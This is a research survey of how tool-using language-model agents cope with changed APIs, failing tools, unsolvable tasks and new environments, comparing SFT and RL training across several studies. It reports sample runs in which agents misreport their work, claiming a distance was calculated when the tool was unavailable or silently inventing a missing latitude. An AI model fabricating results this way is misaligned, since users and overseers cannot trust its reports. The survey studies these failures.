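Training on fixed APIs roughly doubled Llama's accuracy, but most of the gain disappeared when the APIs changed. ToolEVO kept nearly all of its gain, and it did about as well on the original APIs as the models trained on them. On the harder questions with out-of-pattern API changes, the Llama model trained on fixed APIs scored 9.0% and the ToolEVO version scored 28.3%.

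Chen and colleagues say that training on fixed APIs gives a model "stereotypes" that make it trust the descriptions in its prompt too much. The large losses are consistent with this, but they do not show that such training makes a model worse with changed tools than it was before. On average, the models trained on fixed APIs did better than the untrained ones under both kinds of change, except that Qwen did 0.7 points worse on in-pattern changes. Training did lower accuracy on some collections. For example, with in-pattern changes, Llama answered 44% of the easier coffee-price questions correctly without agent training and 14% after training on the original APIs.

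The out-of-pattern changes are also more like the in-pattern ones than their name suggests. GPT-4 made both in the same way, and the APIs were still used to answer questions about the same seven collections. When an agent called an outdated API, the error message recommended the newer one. Agents trained with ToolEVO therefore learned to follow a type of hint that was also available in the test. Many of the dead APIs in ToolBench could not be reached, so an agent trained to follow such hints may do no better there.

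Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested the Llama model on out-of-pattern changes. Without the step that rewrites tool descriptions, accuracy on the easier questions fell from 61.6% to 55.4%. It fell to 41.7% when they removed the reasoning about faulty calls but kept the reasoning about outdated APIs. So much of the benefit came from correcting ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong parameter, and not only from recognising that a tool had changed.

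Chen and colleagues also examined each kind of change separately. Changed parameters did more damage than changed names, perhaps because a familiar name makes the change harder to notice. Changes to the reply format had little effect. Lv and colleagues later tested renamed and failing tools in a synthetic sandbox to avoid the transient noise of real APIs.

### Live tool servers in 2026

Many developers now connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to list its tools and for an agent to call them. MCP makes tools easier to add but does not keep their servers running. *MCPZoo* collected 64,611 MCP servers, but the behaviour of only 37,288 (58%) could be tested, even after an automated system had tried to repair the servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), which cites this figure, warns that hand-picked collections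 favour servers that their curators could get working.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real servers, which offer 220 tools. The agent sees 15 tools per task on average and needs about four of them. The request doesn't name any tools, and the unneeded ones are plausible distractors. To limit changes over time, the benchmark fixes the version of each server and restarts it between runs. The services behind the servers can still change, and calls can run into rate limits and temporary errors.

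A language model judges the final answer against a list of facts that the tools should have revealed. The agent passes if its answer covers at least 75% of them, whatever sequence of tools it used. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which also uses live servers, instead checks whether the agent's calls had the required effects. Each check can list several equivalent tools, so the agent need not use the same one as the run from which the task was made.

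Meta's Muse Spark had the highest pass rate in *MCP-Atlas*, at 82.2%. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. An automated diagnosis assigned one main cause to each failed task. The table gives six of the eleven causes as a percentage of each model's failures.

| Model | Pass rate | No tool call | Wrong tool | Malformed call | Failed error recovery | Stopped too early | Combined results wrongly |
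|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 9.1% | 1.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 1.6% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| o3 Pro | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 17.2% | 4.5% |
| All 20 models | 65.4% | 10.5% | 9.0% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 18.7% | 12.0% |

Across all models, 36.7% of failures were in the tool calls themselves. In the rest, the agent made other mistakes, such as misunderstanding the task, stopping before it had all the facts or misreporting what it had found. Bandi and colleagues conclude that calling tools correctly is no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models.

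That conclusion holds for working tools with current documentation. We can't infer from it that the models generalise to new tools, because many of the servers connect to widely used services such as GitHub, Slack and Notion, which may well have appeared in the models' training. Bandi and colleagues also did not run the tasks without the distractors, so we don't know how many failures the distractors caused. The choice of judge changed a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, enough to reorder the models near the top.

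### Failing to find a tool and failing to use it

An agent can fail with a new tool because it never finds the tool, or because it finds the tool but calls it incorrectly. A better tool search or a better plan helps the agent find the tool, while clearer documentation or practice with error messages helps it call the tool correctly.

Qin and colleagues' results on another benchmark, APIBench, can be used to roughly separate errors in retrieving an API from errors in calling it. In APIBench, the agent must select and call machine-learning models from three online libraries, none of which was in ToolLLaMA's training. The table gives the percentage of correct calls when ToolLLaMA received the right API description and when it relied on a retriever. The last column is the ratio of the two.

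| Library | Right API supplied | API found by retriever | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 88.80% | 16.77% | 0.19 |
| TorchHub | 85.88% | 51.16% | 0.60 |
| TensorHub | 88.62% | 40.59% | 0.46 |

If an agent can make a correct call only when it has found the right API, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{found})\,P(\text{correct}\mid\text{found}).$$

The ratio estimates how often the retriever returned the right API and ToolLLaMA chose it, assuming ToolLLaMA uses an API equally well however it gets it. On HuggingFace, the estimate was about one time in five. ToolLLaMA could use most of these unfamiliar APIs but usually did not get the right one.

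*MCP-Atlas* tests an easier version of the search problem, because the agent is given all the available tools, at most 37, from the start. Choosing the wrong tool accounts for 9.0% of failures, and malformed calls and failed error recovery together account for 17.2%. A separate category, runs without any tool call, makes up 40.1% of o3 Pro's failures, or about 22% of all its tasks. Bandi and colleagues attribute these runs to a poorly calibrated tendency to answer without looking anything up.

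Finding a tool is harder when the agent has to search for it. *SING* (2026), which proposes a method for tool search, describes a failure on an *MCP-Atlas* question about the moon's phase on a particular date. The date combined the day and month when the author of *The Haunting of Hill House* died with the year the book was published. The agent searched for tools that give historical moon phases and for a general encyclopaedia search, but never for one that could look up the author's life. A better tool index would not have helped, because the agent's plan left out the step of looking up the author.

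## Renamed tools, failing tools and impossible tasks in a controlled sandbox

Lv and colleagues wrote their own tools in a local sandbox so that they could avoid the noise of live services and change one thing at a time. They trained one agent by SFT and another by RL on the same tasks, then tested both under more than a dozen such changes.

### The sandbox and the two agents

The sandbox contains a database of places in Beijing, each with a name, phone number, coordinates, district and category. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so a model cannot answer from memory. The agent has twelve tools for looking up these details and for calculating distances and ticket prices.

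Three of the tools form a one-way loop. One finds coordinates from a name, a second finds a phone number from coordinates, and a third finds a name from a phone number. An agent that needs the phone number of the place "jzqkxdvp" must therefore look up its coordinates first. Tasks take one to six steps, and nearly 40% take three or more.

Both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on 6,050 tasks. The test had 880 tasks over a separate part of the database, and none of its alterations appeared in training. The SFT agent imitated successful runs for 800 steps. The RL agent trained with GRPO for 280 steps, with eight attempts per task and the reward

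$$r = 0.8 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.2 \times \text{format}.$$

When the RL agent made a faulty call in training, it received only a basic error code. Lv and colleagues trained both agents on comparable computing budgets until their scores levelled off.

On the unaltered tests, the base model scored 29.3%, the SFT agent 82.3% and the RL agent 91.4%. These figures are calculated from ratios in the study's appendix, which gives absolute scores only for the altered tests. With 880 tasks, the margin of error is two to three points.

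Most alterations affected one tool at a time. Lv and colleagues usually tested each one on three tools (the distance calculator, the coordinate search and the adult ticket price), and the tables below give the averages. All scores cover the full 880 tasks, including those that never need the altered tool, so they understate the damage to the tasks that need it. Price questions make up 34.1% of the dataset, so an agent that failed all of them could still keep about two thirds of its score.

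### New names and misleading names

The mildest changes renamed a tool but kept its description. The price tool "get_adult_cost_by_name" became "fetch_grownup_price_using_name" in one test and "get_1_adult_cost_by_name" in another. In a harsher test it became "Tool_r6t7", so only the description showed what the tool did. The prompt listed the new name each time, whereas in the ToolEVO experiments it still described the old tools.

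Another test kept the price tool's familiar name but changed its description to limit it to calculating service fees and forbid its use for tickets. A tool with an unfamiliar name now performed the price tool's original function.

| Alteration | Base model | SFT agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Synonymous name | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Small addition to the name | 29.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% |
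| Random identifier | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Familiar name, old use forbidden | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |

Ordinary renaming lowered the RL agent's score by about one point and the SFT agent's by four to six. The SFT agent's drop varied widely between tools. Adding "the" to the name of the distance calculator left the agent's score at 81.7%, but adding "1" to the name of the price tool lowered it to 66.9%.

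In one sample run, the SFT agent called "search_map_coordinates" although the prompt listed the tool under its new name, "search_for_map_coordinates". The call returned a message that no such tool was registered. The agent then called the distance calculator with coordinates it had never looked up for the second place. In another sample run, the RL agent used the new name at once.

Both agents did much worse when a familiar name had a new meaning. With the price tool, the rate of calls to the forbidden tool was 23.4% for the SFT agent, 4.8% for the RL agent and 1.6% for the base model. Both kinds of training seem to have made the model more likely to use the old name, SFT far more than RL. The base model's rate may be lower partly because it completes fewer tasks and so reaches the price lookup less often.

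Agents sometimes call the forbidden tool even after noticing its new description. One altered description said that the distance calculator now returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. In a failed run, the agent repeated this correctly in its reasoning, then called the tool with those cities' coordinates and gave the result as its answer to a question about two other places.

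Lv and colleagues conclude that agents trained with SFT rely on tool names, whereas agents trained with RL choose tools by what they do. They add that robustness declines as training continues, but the results in their appendix are more mixed. When the price tool's old use was forbidden, the SFT agent scored 21.1% after 200 steps and 40.8% after 800. The RL agent's score also rose, from 44.2% at step 40 to 64.3% at step 280, but it fell from 82% to 70% as a share of the agent's score with unaltered tools.

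Some format changes had little effect. Both agents stayed within about a point of their normal scores when the prompt required a different keyword for a tool's parameters, or when replies came as plain text instead of structured data.

### Empty replies, error messages and redirections

To test recovery, Lv and colleagues made a tool fail while leaving the agent some way to finish the task. In two of the tests, the failing tool returned either an empty reply or a message that it was unavailable, and the agent had to find a spare tool that could do the same job. In a third, the error message named the replacement. In a fourth, the tool still worked but needed a new parameter value, which the error message supplied, as in "Requires mode=3".

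They also measured how quickly the agent changed its behaviour, with an adaptation score of

$$e^{-(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of invalid attempts. An agent that adapts after one failure scores 1, and one that needs two failures scores 0.37. The SFT agent often averaged close to zero while making only about three calls per task. The formula alone cannot produce such low values from so few calls, so runs that never adapted presumably counted as zero.

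| Condition | Accuracy: base / SFT / RL | Adaptation score: base / SFT / RL |
|---|---|---|
| Spare tool listed, nothing fails | 24.4% / 81.8% / 89.2% | – |
| Empty reply | 19.8% / 55.2% / 62.5% | – |
| Error message only | 22.2% / 55.3% / 67.7% | 0.57 / 0.08 / 0.37 |
| Error message naming a replacement | 23.1% / 57.3% / 89.1% | 0.90 / 0.21 / 0.99 |
| Error message giving a new value | 29.5% / 57.6% / 83.7% | 0.87 / 0.01 / 0.95 |

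When the message named a replacement, the RL agent's score did not drop compared with the test in which no tool failed. The SFT agent's score dropped by more than 24 points, about as much as when the message gave no help.

The base model's adaptation scores show that the SFT agent had lost this ability. Before any agent training, the model usually followed a redirection, with an average score of 0.90. On the distance calculator, its score fell from 0.99 to 0.12 after SFT. RL kept the ability and also made the model much better at the tasks.

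Without a hint, the RL agent was far less robust. Its adaptation score after a bare error message was 0.37, below the base model's 0.57. When the price tool failed this way, the agent's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.3%. That 34-point loss is as large as the share of price questions in the dataset, so the agent probably failed most of the tasks that needed the tool. Empty replies did slightly more damage, perhaps because nothing in them marks a failure.

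An agent can also adapt and still get the wrong answer. When the distance calculator required a new value, the RL agent had a perfect adaptation score of 1.0 but an accuracy of only 68.5%. A version of the same agent saved earlier, after 160 steps, had an accuracy of 78.5% with nearly the same adaptation score.

In a sample run with this error, the SFT agent's next message mentioned that the mode had changed to 3. The agent then invented a meaning for the change (one place was now the "main point" and the other a "sub-point") and looked up a name it did not need. The RL agent repeated the call with mode 3.

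### Changed rules, shortcuts and a reversed order

An agent may use the right tool and still misinterpret the result. In training, the adult price tool returned half the original ticket price. In one test, according to its description, it returned a tenth instead. If the tool returns 18.8 in that test, the original price is 188, but an agent still applying the old rule would calculate 37.6.

Lv and colleagues changed the rule for adult tickets and, separately, for child tickets. The RL agent averaged 92.4%, about the same as with the old rules, while the SFT agent fell to 72.7%. In a sample run with the figures above, the SFT agent stated the new rule correctly but answered 94. Lv and colleagues interpret this as the agent applying the memorised factor of 0.5 in the last step. The answer is half the correct one, but consistent use of the old rule would have given 37.6, so the agent could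 also have made an arithmetic error.

The next tests added shortcuts for the two-step lookups. In one, a new tool found a phone number directly from a name, which had taken two calls in training. The SFT agent averaged 81.0% with only about 1% of its calls going to the new tools, so the old routes evidently still worked. The new tools made up 4% to 15% of the RL agent's calls and 6% to 28% of the base model's.

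Lv and colleagues present this as evidence that RL lets an agent abandon a memorised sequence for a more efficient one, but the effect was small. The RL agent's average calls per task fell from 2.68 to 2.49 at best, and the untrained model used two of the three shortcuts more often than the RL agent.

Both agents' performance fell most when the loop of lookups was reversed. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. In the test, a name led to a phone number, so the agent could find a place's coordinates only after looking up its number. The tool descriptions gave the new order, but both agents often kept following the old one.

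The SFT agent scored 39.7% and the RL agent 43.6%, so each lost about 52% of its normal accuracy. Sampling error could produce the four-point difference between them if their errors were independent. The base model fell from 29.3% to 20.2%, so agent training can't explain all of the loss. The test also changed three lookups at once, which affects more tasks than changing one tool.

The SFT agent's score in this test depended heavily on when its training stopped:

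| SFT training steps | Normal order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80.8% | 13.4% |
| 600 | 81.6% | 15.1% |
| 800 | 82.3% | 39.7% |

Between 600 and 800 training steps, the agent's normal score rose by less than a point, while its score with the reversed order rose by almost 25. This is underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. A developer who watched only the normal score would have had no reason to train for the last 200 steps.

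### Tasks that cannot be completed

In the tests described so far, the agent could always reach a correct answer. Lv and colleagues also created tasks where the right response was to say that no answer was possible. In some, they removed essential information from the request, leaving questions such as "What is the adname for?", where "adname" is the database's label for a district. In others, the agent needed a tool that returned a fatal error, and no other tool could replace it. A separate language model judged whether the agent had declined to answer.

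After fatal errors, the base model declined 12.2% of the time. The SFT agent declined 0.2% of the time at the end of training, and no more than 0.3% at any checkpoint. Lv and colleagues report that the RL agent also rarely declined.

In the sample runs, the two agents failed differently when the distance calculator was unavailable. The SFT agent said that it had calculated the distance and answered 10,343.2 metres. In one run, the RL agent wrote that the tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres and gave that as the answer. In another, it correctly said that it could not calculate the distance.

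The agents made things up in a similar way when a question lacked information. The SFT agent answered the incomplete question about a district with the word "adname", without calling a tool. The RL agent searched for a place named "?", found no record and answered "Unknown". But when a request for a distance omitted one latitude, the RL agent copied the other point's latitude and answered 8,312.0 metres. A user who saw only that number could not tell that the agent had filled in the missing latitude itself.

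### What the explanation rests on

Lv and colleagues report that the SFT agent tends to treat any observation as a success and continue with its memorised plan, while the RL agent responds to observations and often acknowledges in its text that something failed, but still produces an answer.

The measurements support much of this description. The SFT agent's low adaptation scores show that error messages had little effect on its next call, and it almost never refused after a fatal error. The RL agent's scores after redirections show that it used the feedback. The evidence that it recognises fatal errors comes from an analysis, with examples, of the runs in which it failed to refuse.

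Lv and colleagues hypothesise that SFT on clean recordings teaches the model to ignore observations, because each observation confirms that the previous action worked. Adding examples of fatal errors followed by refusals to the SFT data raised the refusal rate above 99%, which gives the hypothesis some support.

For RL, they suggest that the reward creates a bias towards finishing, because it assumes that every task has a solution. They did not test this by changing the reward. The formula also suggests that the incentive to guess was weak in many cases. Suppose a needed tool is broken and a guess has probability $p$ of being right. If a refusal in the correct format earns the format reward, the average rewards are

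$$r_{\text{guess}} = 0.2 + 0.8p, \qquad r_{\text{refusal}} = 0.2.$$

A guessed district might be right one time in ten, which would give 0.28 for guessing. A guessed distance between two randomly chosen places is almost never right, so guessing and refusing get practically the same reward. In such cases, a more likely cause of guessing is that every fully rewarded run in training ended with a definite value. This made such endings more probable everywhere, and there were no unsolvable tasks to counteract the habit.

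Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this idea more directly on mathematics problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with RL, including the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared ordinary training with a version in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable and earned a reward only if the model refused to answer. Every problem came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model did not know.

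| Test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary RL | RL with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Refusals, altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 72% | 72% |

A small change in the training problems thus restored refusals in three of the four models, even for factual questions, but somewhat reduced accuracy. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, still declined only 1% of the altered competition problems. None of these tests involved tools, so they do not show whether an agent trained this way would also decline after a fatal error.

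The reward is probably not the only cause. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) measured how often models invent tool use when they have no suitable tool. RL aimed at better reasoning made this more frequent, even when the models trained only on mathematics without tools. The study also examined models trained by distillation, which imitates another model's outputs, and models with a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. It concludes that the increase is associated more with stronger reasoning than with RL itself.

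Switching on a reasoning mode changes neither the weights nor the reward, so an increase in that case needs another explanation. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), which reviews this result, prompt instructions helped only slightly, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced the inventions but made the model less useful. Shi and colleagues used a different remedy for mathematics, mixing unsolvable tasks into the RL itself.

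### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

Lv and colleagues set out to extend to tool use a well-known claim from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues took an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, trained it on two tasks, and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model gave directions such as "north" in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

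Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of compute. The table shows success rate for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation, both under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
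| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The losses after SFT are more striking than the gains after RL. In text navigation, SFT removed almost all of an ability the starting model already had. RL improved performance in the card game by only three or four points, and part of that gain depended on feedback. RL improved performance under the changed rules by 5.99 points when the model could check and revise its answer ten times, but by 0.48 points with only one check.

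Chu and colleagues also found that every RL run without initial SFT failed, because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. RL also could not rescue a model that had already had too much SFT, because it kept applying the training rule.

The sandbox results support the claim for renamed tools, changed calculation rules and redirections, but contradict it for changes in the user's request. Lv and colleagues reworded some requests, for instance by asking for "the meter gap" between two points, and buried others in a long, friendly message about old notes.

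| User's request | SFT agent | RL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Reworded | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Buried in irrelevant text | 75.2% | 61.0% |

Irrelevant text lowered the RL agent's score by 30 points and the SFT agent's by seven, leaving the RL agent well behind. A general claim that RL grounds an agent in meaning does not predict this result, or that the two agents would do almost equally badly when the order of the lookups was reversed. In this sandbox, RL protected the agent against some changes but made it more vulnerable than the SFT agent to others.

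### The defence of SFT

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that the problem comes from the training data, particularly from instructions that never change. If "up" always means up in training, a model can ignore the part of the prompt that defines the commands. They tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets, by replacing the usual commands with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

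They also built a fake version of the game. Its prompt defined new commands, but the program accepted only the old ones, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the new definitions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Reasoning" means that the training examples included the steps leading to each move. The renamed column is the average over the three sets of new commands.

| Training | Usual commands | Renamed commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake version |
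|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 88% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 58% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT, varied commands and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 67% | 10% | 0% |

The plain SFT model failed completely with renamed commands but scored 93% in the fake version, so it had learned to play but was ignoring the new definitions. When each training example used random words for the four moves, the model learned to read the definitions. Adding reasoning also helped it with harder puzzles. In the card game, combining random words with reasoning again beat RL in most tests, although with a Llama model RL did better on five-card hands, 37% to 23%.

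The comparison favours SFT in some ways. The reasoning examples came from another model that Lin and colleagues had trained with RL on the same tasks, so the best SFT results depended partly on RL. One of the RL models solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, which makes it a weak baseline. The comparison also lacks an RL model trained with varied commands, and such a model might have gained just as much.

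The argument also applies to the sandbox, where the list of twelve tools stayed the same throughout training. The SFT agent could learn to ignore the list, much as the Sokoban model ignored its definitions. But the RL agent trained with the same list and performed much better with renamed tools, so fixed instructions alone cannot explain the gap.

The amount and kind of training experience may explain more of the gap between the RL and SFT agents. The RL agent's advantage after errors may come from having encountered failed calls in training, which were absent from the SFT agent's recordings. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that SFT generalised much better on reasoning tasks when it used as many correct attempts as RL. It equalled RL when both methods had the same total number of attempts, and surpassed it when the SFT data also came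 from a careful mix of sources. Lv and colleagues matched the agents' computing budgets and controlled the amount of input data, but matching budgets does not guarantee an equal number of correct attempts.

Others still accept RL's advantage. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that whether RL generalises better depends on the training conditions, and that many comparisons measure whether a model retains old abilities instead of whether it acquires new ones.

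The base model already followed most redirections, so the RL agent's near-perfect score on them shows mainly that RL preserved the ability. The changed calculation rule is closer to a test of new skill. The base model scored about 29% with either rule, while the RL agent did much better, even with the rule it had never seen.

### How far the results reach

The study trained one small model with each method and reports no repeated training runs. The SFT agent's score jumped between 600 and 800 steps, so the results could depend heavily on which saved version was tested. A larger model, or one with more practice using tools before this training, might retain more of its ability to read descriptions and error messages.

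Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. After 200 steps of SFT, the agent scored 65.6% on the original requests but 84.7% when irrelevant text surrounded them. Extra text should not make the tasks easier, so the agent may have been unstable this early in training, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. For the reversed order, the main text gives a change of −32.5 for the SFT agent after 400 steps, while the appendix implies a loss of 67 points. The loss is large in both, but its exact size is uncertain.

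The domain is also narrow. With twelve tools for one kind of database, the sandbox can include few of the ambiguous descriptions and overlapping functions found in a real tool collection. The prompt specified the format of a final answer but did not mention requests that have no answer, so clearer instructions might raise the refusal rates.

In one check outside the sandbox, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance calculator with a live service from the mapping company Amap, which returns real driving distances, and retrained both agents on its replies. As in the sandbox, the RL agent kept more of its accuracy than the SFT agent when tools were renamed, and it followed redirections that the SFT agent ignored. Both agents did worse after empty replies and rarely declined after fatal errors. Artificial replies are therefore unlikely to have caused the failures, at least for this tool. The check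 did not cover the forbidden use of a familiar tool or the reversed order of lookups, the two tool changes that had most hurt the RL agent's choice and sequence of calls.

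## Moving an agent to an environment it was not trained in

Lv and colleagues changed one tool or rule at a time within a single domain, but an agent that moves to a different domain faces new tasks, tools and observations all at once. In *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of training remains after such a move. They trained each agent by RL in one of five environments and then tested it in all five.

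### The five environments

All five environments work through text. The agent writes a command and reads the reply.

| Environment | What the agent does | Main commands | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | finds a product that fits a written request | search, click | 3,930 | 200 |
| SearchQA | answers questions with a search engine | search, answer | 4,000 | 400 |
| TextCraft | collects ingredients and crafts items in a game | get, craft, inventory | 444 | 100 |
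| ALFWorld | does household chores in a simulated home | go to, open, take, put, heat, clean and others | 2,420 | 200 |
| BabyAI | finds and handles objects in a grid of rooms | turn, move, go to, pick up, toggle and others | 810 | 90 |

WebShop's catalogue has a million products taken from Amazon (*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, 2026). A typical ALFWorld task is to find an object, wash it in a sink and put it in the right place. BabyAI tasks are usually shorter, such as "go to the yellow ball".

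The environments also give different amounts of help. BabyAI includes a list of valid actions in every reply. ALFWorld answers every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent that misspells a command gets no hint about what to correct.

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The agents' skills carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones in the same environment, and from hard to easy, but much less well from one environment to another.

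### How much carried over

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Bold marks the environment in which the agent trained.

| Training environment | BabyAI | TextCraft | WebShop | SearchQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.00 | 33.63 | 28.59 | 31.19 | 26.56 |
| BabyAI | **88.79** | 39.25 | 10.25 | 29.41 | 28.13 |
| TextCraft | 77.95 | **80.88** | 38.30 | 32.19 | 31.50 |
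| WebShop | 79.21 | 40.75 | **86.50** | 33.28 | 24.13 |
| SearchQA | 80.33 | 35.25 | 47.07 | **46.12** | 16.75 |
| ALFWorld | 72.91 | 36.13 | 34.31 | 29.59 | **92.00** |

Training in an environment raised the larger model's score there by about 41 points on average, but raised its score in environments it had not trained in by an average of 3.44 points. The smaller model gained 3.32 points in unseen environments.

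The gains within an environment are in line with earlier work. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 42 to 89 on TextCraft and from 18.75 to 34 on a set of search questions. They suggest that RL works best where rules are clear and actions have obvious effects, and less well where the agent must handle noisy search results.

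The changes behind the 3.44-point average range from +18.48 to −18.34 points. Of the 20 combinations of training environment and unseen test environment, 15 show a gain and five a loss. An early version of the study described transfer to new environments as "weaker" than transfer across difficulty levels. The version accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, calls it "unstable", which fits the individual results better.

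Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. If an agent attempts each of ALFWorld's 200 test tasks once, a success rate of 27% has a 95% margin of error of about six points. Repeated attempts narrow the margin, but a change of one or two points is still weak evidence of a real difference.

Much of the average gain comes from one test environment, BabyAI, where agents trained in other environments gained 10.6 points on average. Such agents gained 4.2 points on TextCraft and 3.9 on WebShop, barely changed on SearchQA, and lost 1.4 points on ALFWorld. Without BabyAI, the average gain would be 1.65 points.

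These gains are easier to compare as a share of what training in the test environment itself achieves. Let $A(i,j)$ be the score of an agent trained in environment $i$ and tested in $j$, and let $B(j)$ be the base model's score in $j$. The share of the gain that carries over is

$$T(i\to j)=\frac{A(i,j)-B(j)}{A(j,j)-B(j)}.$$

On BabyAI, training in another environment gave an average of 49% of the benefit of training in BabyAI itself. The average share was 9% for TextCraft, 7% for WebShop and roughly zero for the other two environments.

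Xi and colleagues attribute this pattern to the test environments. TextCraft and BabyAI require little background knowledge, so an agent can apply what it has learned elsewhere. ALFWorld and SearchQA check actions strictly and give little feedback, which makes it hard for an agent trained elsewhere to correct its mistakes. ALFWorld fits this explanation well, since all its error messages are the same.

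### What a gain in a new environment can mean

An agent may do better in an unseen environment just because it writes fewer malformed commands or stops repeating itself, not because of a skill it learned in training. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* how large such general effects can be.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict ALFWorld's reply to an action, then tested it on ALFWorld tasks, giving it a list of valid actions. In one version, the reward measured how closely the prediction matched the real reply. In a second, the reward compared the prediction with an unrelated reply from the same environment. In a third, a simulated coin flip decided the reward.

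| Reward in training | Tasks completed | Steps with a failed action | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 63.3% | 24.7% |
| Match with the real reply | 37.3% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Match with an unrelated reply | 34.6% | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 19.5% | 1.9% |

The coin-flip model gained 19 points, almost three quarters of the gain from the informative reward. It looped much less and had far fewer failed actions. Che and colleagues also found that the trained models considered more alternatives before acting.

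The experiment shows that a higher score is poor evidence of what an agent has learned, but it does not measure transfer between environments, because the model had processed text from ALFWorld during this training. Training an agent in TextCraft with random rewards and then testing it on BabyAI would show how much of the 10.95-point gain there depends on learning to craft items.

### Why search training helped with shopping

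The largest gain in an unseen environment came from moving the SearchQA agent to WebShop, where it scored 47.07, compared with 28.59 for the base model. This gain of 18.48 points is about a third of the gain from training in WebShop itself. The smaller model gained 7.67 points from the same move.

Both environments require the agent to write a query and pick out the useful part of a long reply. In a sample run, the base model pasted the entire shopping request into the search box, got many irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. The SearchQA agent searched for a few important details, found them on the results page and selected the right product.

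The benefit was much smaller in the opposite direction. Training in WebShop raised the score on SearchQA by 2.09 points, or 14% of the gain from training in SearchQA itself. The similarity between the two environments is the same in both directions, so it cannot alone explain how much transfers.

One possible reason is that SearchQA requires more of an agent when its first query fails. In another sample, the agent trained in SearchQA made its next queries more specific and recovered. An agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search, got the same results and never found the answer. The WebShop agent may not have learned to refine queries either, although Xi and colleagues do not test this separately.

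Other experiments also give mixed evidence on whether agents transfer better between similar environments. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model in six environments, two of which involve negotiating a price. Training in one of these two raised the score in the other from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the other raised the score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. These were the two largest gains in an environment the model was not trained in.

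*State2State* (2026) reports little transfer from RL on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, to ALFWorld, even though their dynamics are related. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) links transfer between environments more closely to how much information they present and how much planning they require than to how similar their text is.

### Why grid-world training harmed shopping

Training in BabyAI cut the 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebShop, a shopping environment, from 28.59 before any agent training to 10.25.

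Xi and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in BabyAI, which supplies a list of valid actions at every step, gradually learns to depend on the list and loses some of its ability to reason over many steps. In an environment without such a list, it then fails to produce valid actions.

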